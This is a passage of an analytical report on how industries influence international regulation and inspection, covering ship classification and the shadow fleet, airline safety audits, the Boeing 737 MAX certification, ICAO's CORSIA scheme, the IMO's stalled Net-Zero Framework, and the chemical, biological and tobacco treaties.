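All these societies take fees from shipowners, so payment by the inspected party does not by itself make inspections useless. The large societies attract newer ships and richer owners, which explains some of the gap between 0.14% and 5.7%, but the gap is so wide that differences in survey quality probably explain part of it too. The Paris MoU reports that serious faults linked to societies remained unusually common in 2025, and interprets this as a decline in the quality of some societies.

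### Tankers outside the system

The certificate matters less to an owner who can find cargo, insurance and a port without it. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers has carried Russian oil without relying on Western services. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned more than 180 vessels, and established classification societies risked penalties if they kept serving them. These societies generally withdraw class from sanctioned tankers, whose owners then turn to small or obscure societies or sail with questionable documents.

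Sanctions can therefore remove the best inspectors from the ships that most need them. An owner who has already lost access to Western insurance and finance has less reason to keep up Western standards. The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List describes shipping regulators and insurers as the arbiters of a complicated sanctions campaign, and says they did not create the shadow fleet.

A classification society can lose the approval of the major societies for reasons other than poor surveys. Their international association expelled the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping in March 2022 because of the war in Ukraine. In the three years to 2025, Paris MoU officials made 146 inspections of ships carrying its certificates and linked no detention to its work.

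Some owners now avoid the flag state as well. Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* describes ships that use a country's flag without its knowledge and carry false registration papers. In April 2025 Estonia stopped the tanker Kiwala, which it said had no valid flag, and inspectors found dozens of faults. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Paris MoU's committee discussed the growing number of fraudulent certificates and decided to draw up guidance for inspectors.

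Detention figures miss most of this trade. Oil tankers had a detention rate of 2.68% in 2025, well below the average for all ships. But port officials can normally inspect only ships that enter their harbours, and many shadow tankers sail past Europe without stopping. Gabon's register grew quickly by accepting shadow tankers, yet only two of the year's 16,474 Paris MoU inspections involved a ship under its flag. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships in transit fall outside its regular controls. The low detention rate for inspected tankers is therefore weak evidence about these ships, and the figures can't show how much more dangerous they are.

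### The airlines' safety audit

Airlines need a licence from their governments to fly, and governments differ greatly in how closely they supervise them. In 2003 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the main trade body for airlines, introduced a common check, the IATA Operational Safety Audit. Auditors examine how an airline manages safety, flight operations, maintenance, cabin crew, ground handling, cargo and security. The airline must correct any failings before IATA adds it to a public register, and must renew its registration, traditionally every two years.

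The airline traditionally chose an audit firm from IATA's approved list and paid it, much as a shipowner pays a classification society. Airlines still need a government licence, but IATA has required all members to have the audit since 2009, and many airlines expect the same of partners whose flights they sell under their own names. An airline that fails can therefore lose business even if its government is satisfied.

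Audited airlines have fewer accidents. For 2024, IATA reported about 0.9 accidents per million flights for airlines on the register and about 1.7 for the rest. IATA presents the gap as evidence that the audit works, but it also runs the audit and represents the airlines that pass.

Audited airlines could have a lower accident rate than other airlines even if the audit achieved nothing. Suppose airlines in well-regulated countries have one accident per million flights and airlines elsewhere have two. If only the first group applies for the audit, audited airlines will have half the accident rate of the others from the day they join. Audited airlines tend to be larger and richer, with newer aircraft and better airports, and airlines that cannot meet the standard are kept off the register. Accidents are also so rare that a few can considerably change a year's result.

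A better test would compare the same airlines before and after their first audit with similar airlines that stayed out. IATA's decision to make the audit compulsory offers a chance to do this, because it forced some members to join that might not have chosen to. Even then, new aircraft or a stricter national regulator in the same years might explain a change in an airline's accident rate. The audit may well prevent accidents by finding faults that airlines then correct, but a simple comparison of accident rates cannot show how many.

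### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Inspectors can be even closer to the company in aircraft certification, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of checking a new design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than most officials could, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and wants it approved on time.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development without making sure that all the FAA officials involved understood the change. The software contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing's representatives had sometimes failed to pass on concerns. In a 2016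 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

Delegation was one of several causes. Boeing made serious design mistakes, and FAA officials missed some of the danger in work they reviewed themselves. But the aircraft lacked the kind of independent check that ships undergo in foreign ports. Other countries largely relied on the FAA's approval until the second crash, when they grounded the aircraft.

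In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act for it and made it illegal for their managers to interfere with them. The FAA had already taken over from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it began to let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks.

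## Industry in the rooms where rules are drafted: aviation and shipping emissions

Airlines and shipping companies face inspection under rules they often help to write. For about 30 years after the Second World War, airlines agreed international fares among themselves and governments approved them. Their trade association now observes and advises at the UN aviation body while governments negotiate emissions limits. At the UN shipping body, some company employees sit in national delegations. Campaigners have accused both bodies of being captured by industry. Shipping provides an unusual test of that accusation, because in 2025 leading industry associations supported a costly climate rule and governments stopped it.

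### When airlines set the fares

In 1944 governments met in Chicago to write a treaty on civil aviation. The United States, which had most of the world's long-range aircraft, wanted airlines to compete freely, while Britain wanted an international authority to control routes and fares. The governments left prices out of the treaty. Airlines founded IATA in 1945, and a year later Britain and the United States reached a compromise in Bermuda. IATA would propose fares between the two countries, and either government could reject them. Many other pairs of countries copied this agreement.

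Airlines agreed the fares at regional meetings called traffic conferences. Each airline had one vote, whatever its size, and a fare needed unanimous support before it went to the governments at both ends of the route. The United States exempted the conferences from its antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors from fixing prices. IATA's enforcement staff looked for airlines that undercut the agreed fares and fined them.

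Tickets cost the same, so airlines competed on comfort, and the conferences regulated that too. In 1958 they argued over what counted as a sandwich, because some European airlines were serving elaborate open sandwiches on a cheap fare that allowed only simple food.

Established airlines gained most from this system. The unanimity rule protected those with high costs, since fares could not fall far enough to ruin them without their consent, and passengers had no vote. But governments owned many of the airlines whose fares they approved. In 1963 the American regulator rejected an increase in transatlantic fares. Britain threatened to act against American airlines that charged the old price, and the United States gave way. Some governments clearly wanted high fares as much as their airlines did, so it is hard to say how much the airlines' seat contributed to keeping fares high.

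The system weakened as cheaper competitors emerged outside it. Charter airlines, which took no part in the fare conferences, carried a large share of transatlantic passengers by the 1970s. IATA's members had bigger aircraft to fill and began secretly selling discounted tickets through travel agents. In 1978 the American regulator challenged the antitrust exemption. IATA then let airlines remain members without joining the fare conferences, and the United States and Europe gradually allowed airlines to set their own prices on most routes. Intelsat lost its protected position in much the same way a few years later, when the United States stopped supporting it.

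### ICAO's environment committee

The Chicago treaty also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now the UN's aviation agency. Most national climate targets leave out emissions from international flights, so governments rely largely on ICAO to deal with them.

ICAO's Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection does most of the drafting. About 30 states appoint members, who agree on the committee's recommendations. About 20 observers, including other states, IATA, aircraft manufacturers, airports and a coalition of environmental groups, may speak and submit papers. The full committee meets every three years. Between meetings, its working groups study questions such as which engines could meet a noise limit or what a fuel rule would cost. The recommendations go to the Council, where 36 states decide whether to adopt them. An Assembly of all member states sets general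 policy.

The working groups probably give companies their best opportunity to influence a rule. ICAO wants its environmental standards to be technically feasible and economically reasonable, and airlines and manufacturers hold much of the information needed to judge both. Officials may therefore reject a proposed limit as impossible based on figures from the companies that would have to meet it.

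Outsiders can see little of this work. Delegates must sign non-disclosure agreements, journalists may not attend, and ICAO does not publish the submissions. The report of the February 2025 meeting came out seven months later, 11 days before the next Assembly, according to InfluenceMap's *Industry Influence on Aviation Hits Cruising Altitude* (2025). The meeting report listed attendees but not their companies, and it did not show who had made which argument.

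InfluenceMap searched LinkedIn for the people named on delegate lists and found 14 industry delegates for every environmental one in 2025, up from ten in 2022 and seven in 2019. Industry supplied 34% of the delegates in 2025 and, by InfluenceMap's calculation, about 31% across four meetings. Eight state representatives in 2025 also worked for aviation or fossil fuel companies.

The ratio is high partly because very few environmental delegates attended. If industry had 34% of the delegates and outnumbered environmental delegates 14 to one, the environmental delegates made up about 2.4% of the meeting. A handful more of them would have halved the ratio while barely changing industry's share. LinkedIn profiles can also be out of date.

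ICAO answered similar criticism in a 2022 Eco-Business article, *UN aviation body pushes back on transparency, influence concerns on sustainability talks*. A spokesperson said that only countries take decisions and that observers provide technical expertise. The point about decisions is correct, but it does not address the influence of those who supply the evidence. The spokesperson also called non-disclosure agreements "not unusual" in work that requires discussing privileged technical information, and added that states do not tell ICAO whether their representatives also work for companies, so ICAO cannot check for conflicts of interest. The ozone treaty's expert panel also meets in private, but its members publish their interests.

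InfluenceMap also points out that ICAO and IATA take similar positions. ICAO has encouraged delegates to raise concerns about proposals to tax aviation to pay for climate programmes, and IATA has long opposed such taxes. But the 1944 treaty already exempted fuel in an arriving aircraft's tanks from customs duty, so governments were reluctant to tax international flights long before they had an environment committee.

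### CORSIA and its changing baseline

ICAO's main climate rule is the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), which its Assembly created in 2016. CORSIA does not cap an airline's emissions. If the whole sector's emissions rise above a baseline, airlines must buy credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere, for example by protecting forests. For now, each airline's duty is

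offsets owed = airline's emissions × (sector emissions − baseline) / sector emissions

and airlines owe nothing in a year when the sector stays at or below the baseline.

Suppose the sector emitted 100 units in 2019 and emits 95 in a later year. With a baseline of 100, no airline has to offset anything. With a baseline of 85, each airline must offset 10/95 of its emissions, or 10.5%. An airline that emits 2 million tonnes would need credits for about 210,000 tonnes. If it cut its own emissions by a tenth, it would still need credits for about 189,000, so the choice of baseline affects how many credits it needs far more than its own cuts do.

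Governments originally set the baseline at the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions, expecting slight growth between those years. The pandemic then grounded much of the world's fleet, and 2020 emissions fell to roughly 40% of their 2019 level, which pulled the average down to about 70%. In March 2020 IATA asked ICAO to use 2019 alone. ICAO's Council agreed in June to do so for the scheme's first three years, with the support of European governments. The sector's emissions stayed below their 2019 level throughout those years, so airlines owed no offsets. In 2022 the ICAO Assembly set the baseline for 2024 to 2035 at 85% of 2019 emissions.

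| Baseline | Level (2019 = 100) | Share to offset if the sector emits 95 | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2019 and 2020 | About 70, after the pandemic | About 26% | Governments in 2016, with IATA's support for the scheme |
| 2019 alone, for 2021 to 2023 | 100 | 0% | IATA, supported by European governments |
| 85% of 2019, from 2024 | 85 | 10.5% | Governments, as a compromise between the first two |

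InfluenceMap concludes that IATA proposed CORSIA, helped to develop it and then successfully campaigned to weaken it. The 2020 decision fits that description well, because IATA publicly asked for the change and got it within three months. It is less clear that the rule became weaker than governments had intended. Without the pandemic, the original baseline would probably have been slightly above 100, and airlines would have owed nothing with emissions at 95. The 2022 baseline is therefore stricter than governments expected when they created CORSIA, but much more lenient than the one their original text would have produced given the pandemic. Airlines' influence on the 2022 decision is also harder to isolate, because countries with fast-growing airlines had their own reasons to want a high baseline.

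Even with a strict baseline, airlines could comply without reducing emissions from their own flights. InfluenceMap cites the UN's climate science panel, which called CORSIA a transitional arrangement "at its best", and IATA itself described it in 2022 as a "stop-gap measure".

CORSIA now has more than 130 participating countries. Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026) reports IATA's estimate that the scheme will have "mitigated" about 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by the end of 2026. But airlines have until January 2028 to hand in credits for 2024 to 2026, so much of this figure probably represents credits they will still owe. Participation has been voluntary but becomes compulsory in 2027 for most countries with large aviation sectors, and IATA expects the scheme to cover about 85% of emissions then. The European Union is considering extending its own,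 stricter carbon market to flights as far as 5,000 km from Europe, and IATA wants it to rely on CORSIA instead.

Airlines also need enough eligible credits to buy. IATA launched an alliance to make 225 to 250 million of them available by spring 2027, and ICAO joined it in October, according to IATA's *ICAO Joins Supporting Alliance for CORSIA EEU Supply* (2026). A larger supply would make it easier for airlines to comply and would probably lower the price they pay. ICAO, which sets the rule, is thus working with the regulated industry's trade body to increase the supply of credits.

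### Company staff in shipping delegations

The UN's shipping body, the IMO, negotiates emissions rules in its Marine Environment Protection Committee, which is open to all member states. The committee prefers consensus but can vote. Trade associations and environmental groups attend as observers, and company representatives can also attend as members of national delegations.

Psaraftis and Kontovas, in *Influence and transparency at the IMO*, examined who attended the April 2018 committee meeting that adopted the IMO's first climate strategy. Shipowners' associations sent about 50 observers. Seven of Japan's 45 delegates also came from a shipowners' association, as did four of Greece's ten. Denmark's delegation included four people from the shipping company Maersk, and Brazil's included five from Vale, a mining company that ships iron ore around the world. Industry advisers in a national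 delegation may speak for the state with its government's permission.

One company can therefore have staff in several delegations. DNV GL, a classification society now called DNV, had four people in Germany's delegation, four in Norway's and two in that of the international association of classification societies. The lists also don't always show a person's employer. A shipping company employee advising Greece, for example, might be listed as a representative of the Hellenic Chamber of Shipping. Environmental groups do the same. Their Clean Shipping Coalition brought 29 people from organisations including InfluenceMap and University College London. Some of the university's staff have also attended through a professional institute without listing their university.

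Private companies run some countries' open shipping registries and help to represent those countries. International Registries, an American company, does this for the Marshall Islands. InfluenceMap estimated that the registry's payments made up about 10% of the government's non-aid revenue. The company has a reason to please the shipowners who pay it, even though a global rule applies to ships under every flag and so should not drive owners from one registry to another.

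Tonnage also determines most of a country's contribution to the IMO's budget. Between 2014 and 2017 Panama paid about £20.5 million and the United States £1 million. Panama and four other open registries together supplied 43.5% of member states' funding, according to Transparency International figures that Psaraftis and Kontovas reproduce. These payments do not give countries extra votes, and InfluenceMap found in 2018 that Panama and Liberia had not been especially active in the climate talks. Large registers have more definite power under the voting rules, because countries with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can object in writing to a rule that the committee has adopted and thereby overturn it.

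### The capture studies and an academic reply

InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017) reported that 31% of national delegations at a recent committee meeting included business representatives. It accused the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), the main shipowners' association, of leading opposition to climate action. The ICS and two other trade bodies had lobbied to delay any climate regulation until 2023. In a reply published by Maritimes.gr, the IMO said that its rules do not limit how states choose their delegations.

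In 2018 Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, criticised the International Maritime Organization (IMO) for the uneven influence of its member states, the role of ship registries, the influence of industry and delegates' lack of accountability. Company employees could help decide a government's position without following any code of conduct or conflict-of-interest rules. Journalists could not name speakers at open meetings without the speakers' permission, and observer groups risked expulsion if they criticised the IMO.

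Psaraftis and Kontovas accept many of these complaints. They would let only government staff speak for states, require delegates to name their real employers and stop companies from using several delegations. They consider classification societies a particular problem, because the societies' association submits more papers than almost any government and its members can also speak through national delegations.

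But Psaraftis and Kontovas found no evidence that the industry was deliberately delaying climate rules, and they criticise how InfluenceMap scored companies and countries. For example, a company lost points for opposing stricter efficiency standards for new ships even if it had a genuine safety concern. They attribute the slow progress mainly to disputes between governments. Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and others insisted that developing countries should have lighter obligations, but the IMO normally applies the same rules to every ship. In October 2018 the committee changed a plan to "prioritise" climate measures into one to "consider" them. Psaraftis and Kontovas think it did so to keep the support of countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United States.

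The shipping industry was also divided. In 2019 more than 100 shipping companies, many of them Greek, asked for speed limits to reduce emissions, while Maersk and the UK's shipping association opposed them. Slower ships carry less cargo in a year, so a limit could also have raised the prices owners charged.

Psaraftis and Kontovas call their findings conjectures because the findings rest partly on their own experience of the committee. Evidence of intent is rarely public, so failing to find any does not clear the industry. Prehn (2025), in a dissertation based on close observation of the IMO, questions a further assumption behind the capture argument, that a weak rule must reflect somebody's interests. Negotiations there can end in a result that no delegation wanted.

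### The Net-Zero Framework

A clearer test came in April 2025, when the committee approved the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. The framework combined a fuel standard with a price on emissions and would have applied to ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce 85% of international shipping's carbon dioxide.

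Each ship would have had two targets for greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy. In 2028 the easier target would have been 4% below a 2008 benchmark and the stricter one 17% below it. A ship whose fuel was no cleaner than the benchmark would have paid $380 a tonne for the first 4% of its emissions and $100 a tonne for the next 13%, an average of about $28 for each tonne emitted. By 2035 the targets would have risen to 30% and 43%. At the same prices, a ship still using the old fuel would have paid an average of about $127 a tonne. The money would have gone into a fund for cleaner fuels and for developing countries.

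A week before the vote on formal adoption, industry groups issued a joint statement of strong support. Clean Shipping International's *Shipping industry backs adoption of IMO Net Zero Framework at MEPC* (2025) lists seven signatories, including the ICS, the World Shipping Council, and associations of European and Asian shipowners. InfluenceMap had accused the ICS, the World Shipping Council, and other bodies of obstruction in 2017.

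Regional rules probably help explain why the shipping associations changed their position. The EU began charging ships for their emissions in 2024, and owners feared that other governments would add their own charges. A global price would also apply to all their competitors. DuPont had similar reasons to prefer an international limit on CFCs to an American one. The associations also had reason to expect that the framework they supported would take effect, because it had passed easily in April and the IMO's leaders expected governments to adopt it.

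Other shipowners wanted changes first. In *Grave concern about the IMO NZF as currently defined* (2025), companies with more than 1,200 ships argued that the targets were too steep and that nobody had checked whether enough clean fuel would be available. They predicted that the framework would raise $20 billion to $30 billion a year by 2030 and complained that it neglected liquefied natural gas. Several of them had a direct interest in the gas because they own ships that carry it. Other signatories included Frontline, a large tanker company, and Bahri, Saudi Arabia's national shipping company.

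### How governments stopped the vote

Adoption needed two-thirds of the votes cast. If the 63 supporters had all voted for the framework again, opponents would have needed 32 votes to block it, twice as many as they had in April. The United States threatened tariffs and port charges against countries that supported the framework. President Trump publicly called it a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping", according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025).

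On 17 October, Brazil asked for a vote on adoption. Saudi Arabia then called for a vote on adjourning the meeting for a year. *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, by the environmental group Seas At Risk, reports that the IMO's lawyers ruled that the adjournment vote had to come first. The adjournment passed by 57 votes to 49. Lloyd's List counted 21 abstentions and eight absences. China and India, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay, while Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus moved from support to abstention, as CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* notes.

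Shipowners may have influenced some of these votes, but too few to decide the result. Greece, which has the world's largest shipowning industry, broke with most of the EU, and Liberia and Panama, whose registers depend on shipowners' fees, opposed the framework. Even if Greece and Cyprus had voted against the delay, and Liberia and Panama had switched from supporting it to opposing it, the motion would have passed by 55 to 53. The American and Saudi campaign better explains the result, although Seas At Risk cautions that not every country that voted for delay opposed the framework itself.

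The shipping industry divided more openly in 2026. In April seven associations, including the ICS and the tanker owners' group Intertanko, urged governments to agree on a way forward, as Cyprus Mail's *Maritime bodies call on IMO states to agree on decarbonisation pathway* (2026) reported. The next day the Liberian, Panamanian and Marshall Islands registries, two classification societies (Bureau Veritas and RINA) and many tanker companies asked governments to consider alternatives. Liberian Registry's *Maritime Coalition Representing Half the World's Fleet Calls for Consensus* (2026) puts the three registers at about 730 million gross tons. On its figures, that is roughly 41% of the world total, so the three countries would need only a little help to overturn a rule. The Marshall Islands' government had campaigned for years for a levy on shipping emissions, which shows how far a private registry's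 position can differ from that of the country whose flag it manages.

Liberia, with Argentina and Panama as co-sponsors, submitted its own alternative, which would set targets every five years according to which fuels and technologies were available. Liberia and Japan both proposed removing the compulsory price, and the Union of Greek Shipowners approached them to work on their proposals, according to *Greek shipowners work with Japan, Liberia on new IMO bunker rules* (Lin, 2026). At the committee's spring meeting, governments agreed to accept new amendments to the text they had approved a year earlier.

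A working group met in November but could not agree on a new text. Most of the states that spoke still supported the original design, according to a University College London summary in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Before the committee met again, 107 shipping organisations called for a workable global agreement (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, 2026).

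The meeting ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote on the framework, so the October 2025 vote to adjourn remains the latest on its future. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said that governments wanted a compromise and that forcing a decision could make later work on the details harder. Governments agreed only on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and that ships would have to comply from 2030. The ICS, which said it was disappointed, still wants a global rule, partly to replace regional carbon charges.

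The outline starts with one target instead of two and leaves the numbers undecided. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes another change, based on an idea from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. A company that missed its target could invest in projects that cut shipping emissions instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return. A delegate told Carbon Brief that most of the money would probably go to profitable projects, leaving small island states until last.

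In September 2025, the dissenting shipowners asked for gentler targets and checks on fuel supply. Governments are now considering proposals that resemble those requests, including slower cuts in the early years and regular reviews of which fuels are available. This is the best evidence that part of the industry may get a weaker rule, but it does not show that the companies caused the change. Oil-exporting governments also wanted a weaker rule, and Bahri is hard to separate from the Saudi government because the Saudi state is its largest shareholder.

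## Industries that helped, blocked or were shut out: chemicals, biotechnology and tobacco

Shipping associations supported a climate rule that governments then stopped. Chemical companies had gone further in 1991, when they asked governments to open more chemical plants to inspection than governments would accept. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed two years later, international inspectors enter private factories that hold trade secrets. Governments tried to create a similar system for biological weapons, but the American drug industry objected to parts of it and the United States rejected it in 2001. In the tobacco treaty, governments promised to protect their health policies from the industry.

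### Chemical companies and the weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. It bans the development, production, storage and use of chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that members comply. Checking is difficult because nearly all the ingredients also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, can be made into mustard agent in one chemical step. Satellite images don't show which product a factory is making, so inspectors have to go inside. The United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

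American chemical companies, some of which made poison gas in the First World War, once opposed bans on chemical weapons. They successfully lobbied the Senate against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons. Attitudes changed during the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange showed companies how much military work could hurt their reputation. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American chemical capacity, began to support a global ban. Its members no longer made chemical weapons and so had no sales to lose, while opposing a ban would have looked terrible. The association also thought it would do better to help shape a treaty than to have one imposed on it.

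In the late 1970s, the Pugwash movement of scientists organised visits for negotiators to factories in West Germany, the United States and Sweden (Trapp, 2012, *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*). In September 1989, diplomats met representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production in Canberra. Trade associations from the main Western producers and Japan promised to work for a ban, and afterwards an industry forum met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators. Trapp, a former OPCW official, believes support from industry and campaigners was critical to many countries' decisions to ratify.

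### What companies declare and what inspectors see

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules by how easily they could become weapons and how widely industry uses them. Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2, which covers chemicals with moderate commercial use.

If a company uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, its government must send the OPCW a forecast at least 60 days before the year begins and a report on actual use within 90 days of its end, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. If a new order changes the forecast, the company must report the change five days in advance. Because it uses more than 10 tonnes, inspectors can visit up to twice a year, with 48 hours' notice, and stay for up to 96 hours. They check that the plant is not making weapons, that the quantities match its declared business and that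 nobody has diverted the thiodiglycol. A factory making a common Schedule 3 chemical faces inspection only if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year, and it gets five days' notice of a one-day inspection.

Any member can also request a challenge inspection of a site, declared or not, in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, but the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters vote. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

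Companies worried most about industrial espionage. In a trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant joined the inspectors and acted as a spy. In two and a half days he learned enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, because he had no inspection duties and was supervised less than the rest of the team. It added that a real spy would probably find it easier to bribe an employee.

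The treaty protects confidential information mainly through managed access. Inspectors may enter, but the host can limit what they see as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer their questions another way. A plant can cover sensitive equipment or route inspectors around unrelated work. It can also ask them to analyse samples on site and to test only for the presence or absence of chemicals on the treaty's lists. Such a test can show that a pipe carrying pesticide contains no mustard agent without revealing the pesticide's recipe.

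Industry helped write these protections. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*, the manufacturers' association also tested the treaty in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants. The companies' main proposal in 1991 would have broadened inspections, even though they had an obvious interest in weak ones. They suggested random inspections of all plants capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, not only plants that already made listed chemicals.

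The proposal also suited Western companies. Most plants making the listed chemicals were in Western countries, so a narrow rule would have burdened them and spared many of their competitors. The US government supported it at first but then worried about secret military sites that stored such chemicals. Some developing countries also wanted fewer inspections. Governments eventually covered many more plants than they had planned, though fewer than industry had asked for. This is good evidence that giving industry a seat can lead to a deeper rule, even though the companies had selfish reasons to want one.

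### Why large producers wanted the treaty

The treaty penalised countries that stayed out, as the ozone and diamond regimes did. Three years after it took effect, members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. American companies therefore stood to lose customers if the Senate refused to ratify. In a letter reproduced in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, the president of the manufacturers' association warned that the country could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales.

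Large companies could also handle the paperwork. One American manufacturer with about 50,000 employees already had some 1,700 people working mainly on data for regulators. The Office of Technology Assessment expected reporting to be proportionately harder for small firms, which fits Stigler's theory about established firms. But the main American small-business federation said it did not expect the treaty to affect its members. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

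Industry still has only a modest formal role in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Member states decide at each annual conference which outside bodies may take part. The OPCW's *Attendance and Participation by the Chemical Industry and the Scientific Community* (2025) admitted two global chemical trade associations and a scientific union, none of which has a vote. Companies have had more practical influence by letting the OPCW train inspectors at their plants.

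Governments have committed the worst known violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares arms agreements to inform AI policy, describes how Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, and how members suspended some of its rights in 2021. Syria's case is a poor test of the treaty's rules for industry, which were designed to stop anyone from misusing commercial plants.

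### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons but gave nobody the power to inspect. The Soviet Union signed it and then built up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff. Other countries learned of its scale only from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992.

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement that would have given the convention a way to check compliance. Members would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit some of them, and a member could ask for an investigation of a suspicious site. The Harvard Sussex Program (2001), a research group on chemical and biological weapons, explained that these measures were meant to make governments less confident that they could hide a weapons programme. On this view, the system could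 be useful without catching every violation.

Biological facilities are harder to inspect than chemical ones. A chemical arsenal requires large amounts of known ingredients, so a factory's purchases and stocks are useful evidence. A biological weapons maker can grow bacteria from a tiny sample in the same kind of tank that produces vaccines, then sterilise the tank before inspectors arrive. Sampling is also more commercially sensitive, because a drug company's most valuable secret may be the microbe itself.

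The American drug makers' association, PhRMA, objected most to routine visits, which inspectors would make without suspecting wrongdoing. A badly handled 1994 visit to a Pfizer plant, coordinated by the State Department, made the industry more wary. But the industry did not oppose all inspections. FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* lists both PhRMA and the biotechnology trade association among the supporters of the chemical treaty.

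The negotiators tried to address the industry's concerns through managed access. Under this arrangement, according to a paper by FAS and PhRMA, governments could take whatever measures they thought necessary to protect confidential information, but had to make every reasonable effort to answer inspectors' questions by other means. Each added protection made the visits safer for companies but also less likely to reveal a violation.

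By June 2001 the chairman had put together a 210-page compromise text, which all 56 participating countries had to agree to. The new Bush administration reviewed it and found 37 serious problems, according to NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text, and the talks collapsed.

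### Who was responsible for the rejection

Mahley's two main objections were that the protocol would not help the United States judge whether other countries were complying, and that it would put national security and business secrets at risk. In *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he denied that drug industry lobbying had decided the matter and said that companies' costs were only one part of the assessment.

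An official would probably deny this whether or not it was true, but the chronology supports Mahley. The United States had said since 1991, four years before the protocol talks began, that the convention could not be verified. Mahley had also represented the previous administration and said he had raised the same objections then. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, says the United States also rejected the protocol because it was unwilling to open the government's own biological defence work to international scrutiny.

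The industry still had some influence on the outcome. Its demands for confidentiality helped weaken the proposed visits, and the government then rejected the protocol partly because the visits would reveal too little. How much this mattered is unclear, because officials who doubted that any inspection could verify the convention might have rejected a stronger text too. Industry opposition most likely made the decision easier, but the government's own doubts would probably have been enough.

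Other governments knew about the same technical problems and reached a different conclusion. Mahley acknowledged that the European Union thought the text was imperfect but would do more good than harm. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the American decision "a huge mistake". The two sides partly applied different standards. Mahley wanted information that could support a judgement about compliance, while supporters wanted to make cheating riskier. A visit might well make cheating riskier without providing enough information to judge compliance, especially if the programme were as large as Biopreparat.

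Some in the industry later took a more active part. CSIS, a Washington research institute, invited more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from drug and biotechnology companies to design trial inspections, citing the chemical industry as its model. By then there was no draft treaty that their work could improve. The convention still had no formal inspection system when Wasil and colleagues reviewed it in 2024.

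### Keeping the tobacco industry out

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control took effect in 2005. Its members agree to measures such as higher taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free public places. Article 5.3 also requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry".

Guidelines that members adopted in 2008 describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry's interests and public health. A cigarette company loses money whenever a customer quits, whereas a chemical company can give up weapons and keep selling solvents. Governments also need less help from the tobacco industry. They can raise cigarette taxes or ban advertisements without knowing how a cigarette factory works, but the people who wrote the chemical inspection rules had to understand chemical plants.

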